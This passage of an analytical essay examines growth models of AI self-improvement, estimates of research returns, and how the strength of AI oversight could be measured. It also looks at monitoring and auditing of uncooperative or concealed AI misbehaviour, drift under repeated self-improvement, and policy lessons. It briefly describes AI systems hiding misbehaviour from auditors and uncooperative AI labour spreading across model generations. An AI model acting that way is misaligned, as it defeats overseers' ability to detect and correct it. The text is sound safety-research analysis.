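Replacing A with B = A^m changes the exponent from p to 1 + (p − 1)/m. If p is 1.5 for A, it is 1.25 for A² and 2 for √A. But the exponent stays on the same side of 1, and an exponent of exactly 1 does not change. The blow-up also happens on the same date, since B becomes infinite when A does.

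An estimate such as p = 1.39 therefore means little until the modeller says what A measures. In the research equation, the assumption that AI labour is proportional to A fixes the scale. In Tadepalli's model, technology "has no natural units", but replacing A by A^m divides x, y and β by the same number, which leaves his two returns ratios unchanged.

The units also affect the comparison between control strength and self-improvement. In the subtractive example with p = 1.5, g was 0.5, u was 0.8 a year, and a system that started at 3 blew up even though u was larger than g. If we divide all capability scores by 100, the same system starts at 0.03 and u is still 0.8, but g becomes 5. The system hasn't changed, yet g is now larger than u. The comparison stays the same only when p = 1, because changing the unit then leaves both rates alone, and raising the scores to a power m multiplies both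 rates by m. For any other p, control has to exceed gA^(p−1), which has the same value in every unit.

Taking the logarithm of a quantity can change its type of growth as well as the exponent. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. Elo is the logarithm of a measure of playing strength based on the odds of winning, so that measure has risen roughly exponentially. Similarly, in the delayed model, A grows faster than exponentially in the long run, but ln A grows only exponentially. A quantity that blows up still does so after taking logarithms, because its logarithm grows without limit whenever the quantity does.

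A blow-up can disappear when the new scale has a maximum. Suppose an AI system makes 10 mistakes per 100 hours of work, and the number falls by 2 every year. The average time between mistakes, A, rises from 10 hours to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50, and becomes infinite after five years. A follows dA/dt = 0.02A², a blow-up with p = 2, but the system has only stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, by analogy with physics, and warns that METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, could behave similarly. An infinite time horizon would show perfect reliability on one kind of task, not unlimited intelligence.

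Local criticality depends on the scale too. In the example with p = 0.5 and g = 0.1 a month, suppose one lab starts at 1 and another at 1.21. After 20 months they are at 4 and 4.41. The second lab's lead has grown from 0.21 to 0.41 in absolute terms but shrunk from 21 percent to about 10 percent. The lead therefore fades under a reproduction number defined on the logarithmic scale but is amplified under one defined on A. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses the logarithmic scale, where the threshold coincides with r = 1, and describes that scale as a local coordinate, not a universal measure of intelligence.

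### Does the growth elasticity survive rescaling?

Jafari and colleagues propose to test for runaway growth by measuring an elasticity, the percentage change in the speed of growth for each 1 percent rise in capability. For dA/dt = gA^p, the elasticity is p. They claim the elasticity does not depend on the benchmark weights or on "any strictly monotone rescaling of individual losses", where a loss is an error score on one benchmark.

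The power rescaling is a counterexample. With a single benchmark, capability is a function of one loss, so rescaling that loss can turn A into A². This preserves the ranking of systems but lowers the elasticity from 1.5 to 1.25.

Even adding a constant changes the elasticity. If B = A + b, the two measures grow at the same speed, but a 1 percent rise in B is a different amount of progress from a 1 percent rise in A. The elasticity becomes

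p × (A + b)/A = p(1 + b/A)

If p is 0.8, A is 10 and b is 5, the elasticity is 1.2. A test with a threshold of 1 would then raise an alarm, even though growth is slower than exponential and cannot blow up. The effect of b fades as A rises, so a shift barely changes the elasticity at very high capability, but nobody can measure that elasticity today.

This matters for the paper's own scale, which sets capability to zero at a reference date. A measure that grows exponentially has an elasticity of 1 at every date. If we subtract its value at the reference date, the elasticity is 0.5 when the original measure has doubled and 0.9 when it has risen tenfold. Choosing a later reference date would therefore lower the elasticity even if AI progress were the same.

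The claim about benchmark weights also fails. If one benchmark score rises by the same amount each year and another doubles each year, an index dominated by the first has an elasticity near 0, while an index dominated by the second has an elasticity near 1.

Jafari and colleagues also claim, correctly, that blow-up still occurs after multiplication by a positive constant and the addition of any constant. They are wrong to extend this invariance to the number they propose to measure. Fixing one scale in advance would make results comparable, but it would not make 1 the right threshold for that scale over a limited range of data.

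### The unit problem in S/A

The ratio of safety capability (S) to capability (A) depends on the scales used to measure them. Suppose that S = A^0.8, so that S/A = A^(−0.2). The ratio falls to about 0.25 when A reaches 1,000 and continues toward zero. Now suppose that someone else measures safety as S^1.5, which ranks every level of safety in the same order. Their ratio is A^1.2/A = A^0.2, which rises to about 4 when A reaches 1,000 and keeps growing without limit. The systems, safeguards and dates are the same in both cases, so whether safety appears to fall behind or pull ahead depends on the choice of scale.

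The race between capability and safety has the same problem. Measuring safety as S^n divides β_S by n and leaves λ_S unchanged. With λ_S = 1 and β_S = 1, the difference λ_S − β_S is 0, which is below the 0.39 that safety needs to keep pace. If we measure safety as S² instead, the same research has β_S = 0.5 and the difference is 0.5, so S²/A rises without limit. The race theorem is correct on both scales, but whether it implies that safety keeps pace depends on the choice of scale, which the equations do not determine.

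Capability, A, is less arbitrary in that model because research labour is proportional to it. The model places no similar constraint on S, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that using S/A to judge whether oversight is adequate is a modelling assumption.

Part of the race theorem still holds when the units change. If S stays finite while A becomes infinite, S² also stays finite, so measuring safety research in different units cannot keep it from running out of time.

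One solution is to define safety in terms of something people care about, as Gan's hazard model does with the reduction in risk. Another is to estimate how much safety each level of capability requires. Suppose the requirement is 2√A and safety is again A^0.8. Safety is then inadequate until A reaches about 10 and adequate afterwards. Measuring safety as S^1.5 gives the same crossing point, provided the requirement is converted in the same way. Estimating the requirement is much harder than computing a ratio, but without that estimate, the trend in S/A cannot show whether AI systems are becoming safer.

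### Which findings survive

The table covers the changes worked through above. "Change of unit" means multiplying a measure by a positive constant.

| Finding | Survives | Can fail under |
|---|---|---|
| r above 1 leads to a blow-up | random steps, change of unit, A^m, A + b | fixed delay, floor on generation time, limited compute, human-only tasks |
| r above 1 makes growth faster than exponential | fixed delay, change of unit, A^m | limited compute, human-only tasks, ln A |
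| u above g stops growth when p = 1 | fixed delay, change of unit, A^m | any other value of p |
| The growth elasticity has a particular value | change of unit | A^m, A + b, different benchmark weights |
| S/A falls to zero | change of unit for A or S | S^n |

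## Can the growth rate and the strength of control be measured?

For growth, researchers have tried to estimate the returns ratio r from data. This ratio is the number of times AI software doubles when research effort doubles. Control strength has no comparable estimate, and researchers have not even agreed on a unit for it.

### Estimating the returns ratio

When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r can be calculated in the same way as for computer chips:

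r = λ/β = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

For example, if software doubles every year while research effort grows by half, r is ln 2/ln 1.5, or about 1.7.

Chan and colleagues' central values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, give r = 1.39, but one estimate they cite has a 90 percent interval of 0.73 to 2.09. According to a news report by 董, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, their central estimates from three subfields of AI range from about 1.2 to 1.9. If research were fully automated and returns stayed in that range, AI progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half.

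*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates a median r of 1.2. It starts with data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers, and then makes a series of adjustments.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
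| Efficiency gains also make AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design for | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The adjustments affect the final estimate more than the starting data do. The first doubles r as a compromise between machine learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. If everything else stayed the same, a factor of 1.7 would give a final estimate of almost exactly 1, and a factor of 2.5 would give 1.5. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and gives acceleration a probability of about 60 percent.

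Even a precise value of r would not be enough to date a blow-up, because steady growth gives only the ratio of λ to β. Forethought's median values correspond to a return on labour of 0.3, after allowing for the role of compute, and a β of 0.25. The growth exponent is then 1.05, compared with 1.39 for the values from Chan and colleagues. If growth starts at the rate used earlier, one doubling every 4.5 months, blow-up comes after 130 months with Forethought's values and 16.65 months with those from Chan and colleagues, although the two values of r are fairly close.

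The starting rate is uncertain too. Forethought asks how much faster software would improve if AI systems replaced every human researcher with 30 equally capable ones, each thinking 30 times as fast. Five AI researchers estimated the speed-up in overall progress. The geometric mean of their answers was 5, which Forethought converts to a tenfold speed-up in software. When they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, the corresponding figure was 28. A simple economic model gives 15.

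Forethought settles on a range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up, with a median of 8. The median is lower than most of its individual estimates, partly because earlier AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements. In the growth equation, the initial speed-up multiplies the improvement coefficient g. Forethought assumes that software recently doubled every three months. With a growth exponent of 1.05 and no limit on software, growth blows up after 43 months if the initial speed-up is 2 and after 2.7 months if it is 32.

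In Forethought's model, software has a limit, and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 when software is a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress then slows down.

### Why historical data may not be enough

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the number of researchers and the compute available for experiments have both grown roughly threefold a year. Because the two grew together, it is hard to tell from historical data which of them caused the progress. After automation, AI labour could grow quickly while compute for experiments stays limited.

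If r was 1.39 while labour and compute grew together, but labour accounted for only half of the effect, then the relevant ratio is 0.69 when only labour grows, and progress slows. For progress to accelerate, labour must account for at least 72 percent of the effect. Forethought reduces its estimate by only a quarter for the loss of compute growth, arguing that the most informative experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs and that rising compute has not increased the number of these a lab can run. If it reduced the estimate by half instead, the final estimate would be 0.8.

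Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace compute in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued for a different approach in their 2025 article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

One such experiment would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. In an invented example, doubling a team's labour makes progress 25 percent faster, doubling its compute makes it 40 percent faster, and doubling both makes it 75 percent faster. The corresponding exponents are 0.32 for labour, 0.49 for compute and 0.81 for both. If r was 1.39 when both inputs grew together, β is 0.81/1.39 = 0.58, and the ratio for labour alone is 0.32/0.58 = 0.55. That would be strong evidence against an explosion driven by AI labour alone.

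Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that such an experiment would be expensive. Labs could save money by varying AI labour instead of human labour. They could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be less reliable, but they would address the right question.

### Breaking the feedback into parts

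Cunningham and colleagues look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or compute. They divide the feedback into three effects and multiply them:

- the return to research, which is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for a given growth in research effort
- the increase in effective research effort when AI systems become more capable
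- the increase in AI capability when algorithms become more efficient

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. To estimate the effects, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third effect at 6.5, which means that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 15 points to the index.

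The second effect must then be at least 1/6.5, which means each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by at least about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues use reports of how much AI speeds up engineers to estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents. The product of the two effects is then about 0.6, below the required 1. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but has been getting stronger.

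The choice of index does not affect this product. If each old point on the scale became two new ones, each new point would add half as much to research productivity, but a given gain in efficiency would add twice as many points.

The estimate of algorithmic progress matters much more. Cunningham and colleagues list several published figures, and the table shows what each would imply if the other values stayed the same.

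| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Growth per year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| Main training run, frontier models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| Main training run, value used | 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| All algorithms, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| All algorithms, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

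With the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, a gain of 9 percent per point is enough. The conclusion that feedback is too weak therefore depends on which estimate is right. The method also assumes steady growth, so it becomes less reliable just as growth begins to accelerate.

The 9 percent figure is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to calculate it, by multiplying the share of research spending used to run AI systems by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3, which measures how valuable greater capability is compared with running more copies. This method gives 9 percent only if labs spend 30 to 60 percent of their research budgets on running AI systems. No lab publishes its share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on researchers and experiments, so the two methods are hard to reconcile.

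In a note for METR, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose". They are least certain about how capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A measured product above 1 could also be temporary. Suppose a training process has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that part's compute use to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Feedback might look strong while the easy improvements lasted and then fade. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, especially where results are easy to check. They also warn that AI systems could become much better at optimising algorithms without improving nearly as much at economically valuable work.

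### Automation figures measure activity

AI companies have published many figures on their use of AI in research. Anthropic reported that 26 percent of work was done with only high-level supervision, and OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays of agent activity for each human workday by mid-August 2026. Li and colleagues point out that the OpenAI figure measures neither effective research labour nor r, and that more compute also contributed to the increase in activity.

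To convert agent workdays into research effort, we would need to know how much each one is worth relative to a human workday. The agents would add 31 percent to the human effort if an agent workday were worth a tenth of a human one, and 155 percent if it were worth half. Even a perfect conversion would measure only research effort, while r also depends on how much progress that effort produces.

Better reporting would help. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Chan and colleagues want companies to disclose the automated share of research, the rate of progress, and how they allocate research spending. The automated share alone is not enough to estimate r, but the other two could help. Cunningham and colleagues would add the training compute of recent models, staff numbers by role, and spending on experiments and on running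 AI researchers.

In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, feedback can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up, so observers cannot simply wait for a speed-up to detect the change.

### What an ideal observer could learn

Li and colleagues ask what could be learned from the data if the growth model were exactly right. They first choose a log-normal distribution for r that matches the interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Under this distribution, the probability that r exceeds 1 is 0.74. They stress that this calculation does not validate the distribution or the interval.

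If r exceeds 1, the median time to blow-up is 17.3 months, with a 15 percent chance of more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten. The long waits come from values of r just above 1. With β and the starting growth rate fixed, blow-up takes about five years at r = 1.1 and about 54 years at r = 1.01. The average waiting time is infinite, even though blow-up is certain for every r above 1.

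Even when r is known, the random timing of improvements leaves the date uncertain, especially if progress comes in a few large steps.

Li and colleagues then consider an observer who has to decide whether progress is accelerating or growing at a steady exponential rate, with at most a 5 percent chance of error in either case. The table uses r = 1.39. Its last three columns describe the moment when the observer has seen enough improvements to decide, assuming progress is accelerating.

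| Size of each improvement | 90% range for blow-up (months) | Improvements needed | Growth in capability by then | Average months elapsed | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 3.6 times | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 17 times | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 512 times | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 100,000 times | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Small improvements make detection easier, even though the observer needs more of them. Each 1 percent improvement speeds up the arrival of the next by only 0.4 percent, far too little to notice in one random waiting time. But the improvements come so often that the 130 needed take less than seven months. When every improvement is a doubling, the nine needed take more than 17 months, and by then progress is about eleven times as fast as at the start.

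Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. The size of an improvement is a free parameter in the model, and Li and colleagues say it has no direct empirical counterpart.

The forecast's relative uncertainty stays the same as the blow-up approaches. With doubling-sized improvements, the remaining time at any stage averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. A response that takes a year has a 95 percent chance of being ready in time only if people start it while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the example, the expected doubling time is 4.5 months at the start, so it is already too late for a 95 percent chance.

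The test is very favourable to the observer, who sees every improvement, knows exactly when it arrived, and knows the initial rate of progress. The observer also knows how strong any acceleration would be and that it would have begun with the first observation. A real observer might have years of steady growth on record and have to work out whether something changed last month. Checking again after every improvement would also produce more false alarms than a single test.

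Li and colleagues estimate, using an unproven approximation, that an observer who does not know the initial rate needs about 1.6 times as many improvements. With 1 percent improvements, that would leave about 7.5 months instead of 10. If the observer also does not know how strong the acceleration is, no fixed number of observations is enough to detect every case, because the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak.

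Deciding what to count is also hard. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI system. The manuscripts belonged to 372 families of related results, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later after somebody found a sign error. An observer could count 722 improvements, 719, 372 or far fewer, depending on which results matter for later research.

Real observers may have information that the test leaves out, such as access to a lab's internal experiments. This could make detection faster than in the table. But someone who sees only occasional model releases is in a much worse position than the ideal observer.

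### What would count as a measurement of control?

Control is a rate per year in the subtractive equation, an index in the race between capability and safety, and a repaired fraction in EleutherAI's model. A researcher therefore has to choose a model before deciding what to measure.

To measure restraint, a lab could compare research teams that work under a control with similar teams that do not. Suppose a review process has no effect at a capability of 1 but slows research by 30 percent at a capability of 10. The process could have imposed a fixed slowdown that started somewhere between those two levels, or it could have reduced the growth exponent by 0.155. At a capability of 100, the fixed slowdown would still be 30 percent, but the lower exponent would slow research by 51 percent. The lab therefore needs measurements at several levels of capability to predict whether the review process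 could prevent a blow-up.

Audit findings are an easier proxy to obtain, but they depend on both how much misbehaviour occurs and how well auditors detect it. The detected rate of 2.5 percent in EleutherAI's calibration could mean a true rate of 2.8 percent if auditors catch 90 percent of cases, or 8.3 percent if they catch 30 percent.

Auditors could estimate their detection rate by planting known problems. If they caught 12 out of 20, the estimate would be 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 36 to 81 percent. A detected problem rate of 2.5 percent would then imply a true rate between about 3 and 7 percent. But people can plant only the kinds of problem they have thought of, and an AI system that hides its behaviour may be harder to catch.

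Retrospective audits could help estimate how many problems earlier audits missed. Suppose auditors find 20 problems when a model is released, then find another 30 in the same model a year later with better tools. The first audit caught at most 40 percent of the problems. Repeating this for several generations of models could show whether audits are keeping pace with capability. Each model has to be given the same amount of time after release, because auditors have had longer to find what they missed in older models. Even then, the comparison provides little information about the newest model, whose hidden problems matter most.

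The parameters of the race between capability and safety are harder to estimate. Even if researchers agreed on a scale for S, they could estimate only the returns ratio for safety research from steady growth, and that ratio does not determine whether safety keeps up with capability. To estimate λ_S and β_S separately, labs would have to deliberately change safety effort and measure how much the pace of safety research changes.

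The hazard is even harder to measure, because nobody can estimate the frequency of catastrophes by waiting for them. If a system passes n independent tests without a serious failure, the tests give only an upper limit on its failure rate, about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million such tests, and the result applies only if the tests resemble real use.

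### Alignment drift over repeated improvement

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a language model's behaviour drifts as it repeatedly tries to improve its work. The experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 189 tasks, 63 each from benchmarks for coding, truthfulness and mathematics. The model had up to 20 improvement cycles per task. The system was meant to stop a run if drift or the risk of losing earlier gains became too high, if a cycle met none of the safety constraints, or if quality stopped improving.

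Their Goal Drift Index combines changes in the meaning, statistical distribution, structure and vocabulary of the outputs. They set the weights and the warning threshold of 0.44 using human judgements of drift from 18 tasks with three cycles each.

| Domain | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
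| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Drift rose at first and levelled off after three to five cycles, and average drift stayed below the threshold in every domain. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that a system can improve itself while preserving its alignment. They also found that the first improvements caused the least drift relative to the quality gained, and they suggest stopping after five to seven cycles.

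The drift index is a weak proxy for alignment. All 170 violations occurred in the truthfulness tasks, and more than half were fabrications, but average drift was only 0.034 higher in those tasks than in coding. The spread between tasks within each domain was more than three times that difference. Some drift is also desirable, since a model that corrects a wrong answer has to change its meaning, while a model that is misaligned from the start and never changes has no drift.

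Sahoo and colleagues report some conflicting results, which make their findings on long-run stability hard to use. They state both that 27.5 percent of tasks converged and that 91.5 percent did. Their count of 173 out of 189 matches the higher figure, but they write in a figure caption that most tasks did not converge within 20 cycles. They also attribute 117 losses of earlier gains to one task, although a task could run for at most 20 cycles.

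To estimate the effect of the safeguards, researchers would have to run the same tasks with them switched off. They could then compare the runs to estimate how much the safeguards slow improvement and how much they reduce harmful behaviour. A result on 189 short tasks might not carry over to AI research, where one system's mistakes can affect its successors.

To measure EleutherAI's leakage rate, each cycle would have to produce a new model that helps build the next, and auditors would have to measure how much misbehaviour arises in the successors of well-behaved systems. The central estimate of the rate is 0.062, and the plateau disappears at roughly 0.08. Even if the auditors caught every case, they would need about 2,200 independent tasks to tell these two values apart with a 5 percent chance of error in each direction.

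## Which policy conclusions can such models support?

A model with poorly measured parameters can still inform policy, because some conclusions need far less precision than others. Someone might use a model of AI growth to argue that runaway improvement is possible, that more monitoring would reduce the danger, that monitoring should triple, or that governments have 17 months to act. These are claims about possibility, direction, size and date, and each needs evidence from outside the model.

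| Claim | Example | Evidence needed beyond the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Better software alone can keep speeding up AI progress | Signs that real research contains this feedback and that no known limit stops it early |
| Direction | More monitoring lowers the uncooperative share of AI labour | Reasons to think that side effects do not outweigh the main effect |
| Size | Monitoring has to triple | Measured parameters, a justified target, and the costs on both sides |
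| Date | Capability blows up after 16.65 months | All of the above, the starting growth rate, and confidence that the mechanism will last until then |

Toy models are most reliable when they refute a general claim. For example, oversight can fall behind even when growth stays exponential, which is a counterexample to the claim that preventing a blow-up is enough to keep AI safe. The counterexample doesn't require data, but showing that a real lab is in the same position would.

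The direction of a policy's effect is easy to get wrong. Better safety technology lowers risk if developers carry on as before, but it may not if they respond by building more powerful systems. A modeller has to look for such responses before trusting the direction a model predicts.

Conclusions about dates are the most fragile. A doubling time of 4.5 months has already given blow-up dates of 16.65 and 19 months, depending on how the modeller defines doubling time. Li and colleagues use a third definition, which sets the starting growth rate at 1/4.5, or 22 percent a month, and gives a blow-up after 11.5 months.

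### When several models agree

A conclusion deserves more trust if it doesn't depend on one modeller's simplifications. In his 1966 paper *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the ecologist Richard Levins recommended studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they all give the same result, it probably comes from what they have in common.

The philosopher Michael Weisberg set out the procedure in more detail in *Robustness Analysis* (2006). The analyst finds a result that several models share, identifies the common structure behind it, and tests how far the link between structure and result survives further changes to the models. This yields a conditional statement that if the structure is present and nothing interferes, the result follows. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober had objected in 1993 that agreement among models proves little when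 all of them may be false. Weisberg's version partly answers this objection because it still requires evidence that the structure exists in the world.

Some of these models support the advice to act early. When p is above 1, subtractive control has to be stronger the later it starts, and a larger safety share gains less time the later it is adopted. In Li Gan's hazard model, an early pause removes much more risk than a late one.

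The agreement is weaker than it appears because the first two results concern only growth and leave out how useful safety work is at each stage. In Gan's model, the best time to begin a pause comes later than the start if early safety knowledge goes partly out of date and stronger systems speed up safety research. The models therefore support early restraint as a way of gaining time better than they support any particular date for a pause.

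Models may also agree because one derives from another. Li and colleagues' version with random improvements has the same threshold, r = 1, as the smooth equation it came from. This shows that one kind of randomness does not change the threshold, but it isn't independent evidence for the feedback. They claim robustness only within their own family of models, which excludes setbacks and returns that change over time.

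### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

A close fit to two thousand years of data doesn't guarantee that a mechanism will last. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) modelled world population with the same kind of equation as the simplest models of AI growth. It assumed that a larger human population copes better with its environment and grows faster per head, because people can communicate and form coalitions. Biologists usually assume the opposite, that crowding slows a population's growth.

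They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. In the notation used for AI growth, the best fit has p ≈ 2.01, with a typical error of about 7 percent. The fitted population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take 5.5 years.

The forecast also seemed to become more precise over time. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They claimed to be extrapolating only 4 percent beyond their last observation, which meant 4 percent of the time since the birth of Christ. Over that period, the extrapolated population rose from under three billion to infinity.

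The formula predicted world population well for decades. It gives 5.6 billion people for 1994, and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of schedule that year. For 2020 it gives about 27 billion, but the actual population was under 8 billion.

The mechanism behind the formula stopped holding long before population totals departed from it. The formula sets the annual growth rate at 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or 3 percent in 1994. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2 percent in the late 1960s and had fallen to about 1.5 percent by 1994. Population still matched the formula that year only because it had previously grown faster than the formula required.

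In the past, more people produced more technology, which supported more people. Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, says this loop broke in the 1960s, when population growth slowed. Technology kept improving, but it no longer made the supply of people working on it grow faster. Alexander suggests that AI could restore the loop by turning money into researchers.

The corresponding link in the AI models is the assumption that research effort grows in proportion to software quality. This link would weaken if, for example, labs used most of their extra capacity to serve customers, or if experiments became the bottleneck. Benchmark scores alone might not show the change for some time, just as population totals concealed the change in growth. Measuring research effort directly would reveal it sooner.

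Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) treats the doomsday date as a joke with a serious and correct point, that a doubling time shrinking towards zero means some fundamental change must be coming. Von Foerster and colleagues also proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to bring families down to just over two children. The world average is now close to that, although nobody built a worldwide one. Their equation showed that the trend had to end, but not what would end it or whether a new policy would be necessary.

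### Pindyck's objection to climate models

Climate economists have argued about how far a model with guessed parameters should guide policy. Their integrated assessment models combine simplified models of the economy and the climate, and governments have used them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), the economist Robert Pindyck called these models "close to useless" for policy analysis. He objected that modellers choose influential inputs such as the discount rate, that the link from temperature to economic damage has little basis in theory or data, and that we learn almost nothing from the models about the chance of a catastrophe.

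Two economists who agree about every detail of the climate could still recommend very different carbon taxes if they use different discount rates. A thousand dollars of damage a century from now is worth $226 today at a discount rate of 1.5 percent, but $7.60 at 5 percent.

John Weyant, and separately Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, defended the models in a 2017 exchange with Pindyck. They accepted that the models had serious gaps, but the models also help people compare policies under the same assumptions and find out which uncertainties matter most. A government that writes an emissions rule needs some value for the damage the rule avoids, and leaving that damage out amounts to valuing it at zero. Pindyck, who also favoured action, was willing to start with a rough carbon price and wanted to rely more on expert judgement about extreme outcomes.

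AI growth models have less evidence behind them than climate models, which can draw on physics and long temperature records for part of the problem. Nobody has observed fully automated AI research. Pindyck's criticism therefore applies more strongly to AI growth models when they are used to make claims about size and date. The modellers' reply still holds when they are used to compare options or to find out which parameter would change the answer.

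### Is safety underinvested?

EleutherAI concludes from its model that safety is "significantly underinvested" and suggests roughly tripling investment. It bases that figure on the increase in monitoring that would keep the uncooperative share of AI labour below 10 percent. The recommended increase depends heavily on this somewhat arbitrary threshold. The next table gives the solutions to the model's long-run equations for other targets, with everything else at its central value.

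| Highest acceptable uncooperative share | Monitoring productivity needed, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times |
| 15% | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 2.9 times |
| 7% | 6.7 times |
| below 5% | no amount is enough without faster repair |

To choose between these rows, we would need to know how much harm each share causes and how much the monitoring costs. The model includes neither, and EleutherAI says it is not well suited to capturing the downsides of control. One reason is that its repairs never affect cooperative work by mistake. If monitors flagged half of all uncooperative tasks and 2 percent of cooperative ones, and 5 percent of tasks were uncooperative, 43 percent of the flagged tasks would be cooperative. A large increase in monitoring could then block a lot of useful work, including safety research.

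Any estimate of the investment needed to raise productivity is also doubtful. Comparing its model with the *AI 2027* scenario, EleutherAI says that research productivity could plausibly rise with the square root of investment. Tripling monitoring productivity would then take about nine times the investment.

Extra monitoring may also be unnecessary if little misbehaviour propagates itself, while even a threefold increase may be too little if leakage rises.

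The model supports only the conditional claim that today's monitoring will not keep misbehaviour below 10 percent if misbehaviour comes to propagate itself at about the assumed rates. This is a good reason to measure propagation and prepare to expand monitoring. Race models, in which a developer bears the cost of its precautions while others share the benefit, better support the broader view that developers spend too little on safety.

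EleutherAI's other main recommendation, which it considers more robust, is that the AI industry should become able to change course quickly when warning signs appear. This recommendation depends less on exact parameters because observed misbehaviour usually rises with true misbehaviour, unless the change is very gradual. But the model holds policy fixed throughout each run, so although it supports the claim that there would be a warning, it does not measure how much a fast response would achieve.

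### Preparing for an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues accept that the equation behind their analysis eventually breaks down. Infinite progress in finite time is impossible, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They add that economists have checked such equations against growth of a few percent a year, well below the rates that an intelligence explosion could produce.

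Their policy priorities depend on what happens before the breakdown. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then under their central estimates, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, when software would be about 370 times better than at the start. The blow-up would follow two months later. The peak pace depends on how much of that 370-fold improvement is possible before returns fall. Progress would peak at six times its original pace if the acceleration ended after a hundredfold improvement, and at about 2.5 times if it ended after a tenfold improvement.

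Chan and colleagues want policymakers to obtain more information about automated AI research, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare society to adapt to one. Obtaining more information is the easiest of these to justify, because uncertainty is a reason to collect it. They cite 90 percent intervals for r of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21 in three subfields of AI. Only the last lies entirely above 1. The reports they propose would also cover who approves the internal use of AI research systems, how people oversee those systems, and what incidents occur. Such information is worth collecting if it can change a decision, so governments should work out beforehand what they would do if the reports showed strong feedback.

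How much evidence the other two priorities need depends on their cost. In an invented example, an explosion would do 50 units more damage to an unprepared society than to a prepared one. Spending 1 unit on preparation is worthwhile if the probability of an explosion is above 2 percent. A long halt that costs 30 units and avoids the same damage is worthwhile only above 60 percent. A plausible mechanism may be enough to justify emergency plans or research on how to verify an agreement. Justifying a halt requires a much better estimate of the probability, which the growth equation does not provide.

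This reasoning could justify preparing for almost anything, since a modeller can make many unlikely events possible on paper. The case for preparing therefore depends in important part on evidence that AI systems already do a growing share of AI research. Preparation can also do harm. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse badly designed powers by slowing down every company except a favoured one. They ask policymakers to weigh this risk and the harm from delayed progress against the risks of an explosion.

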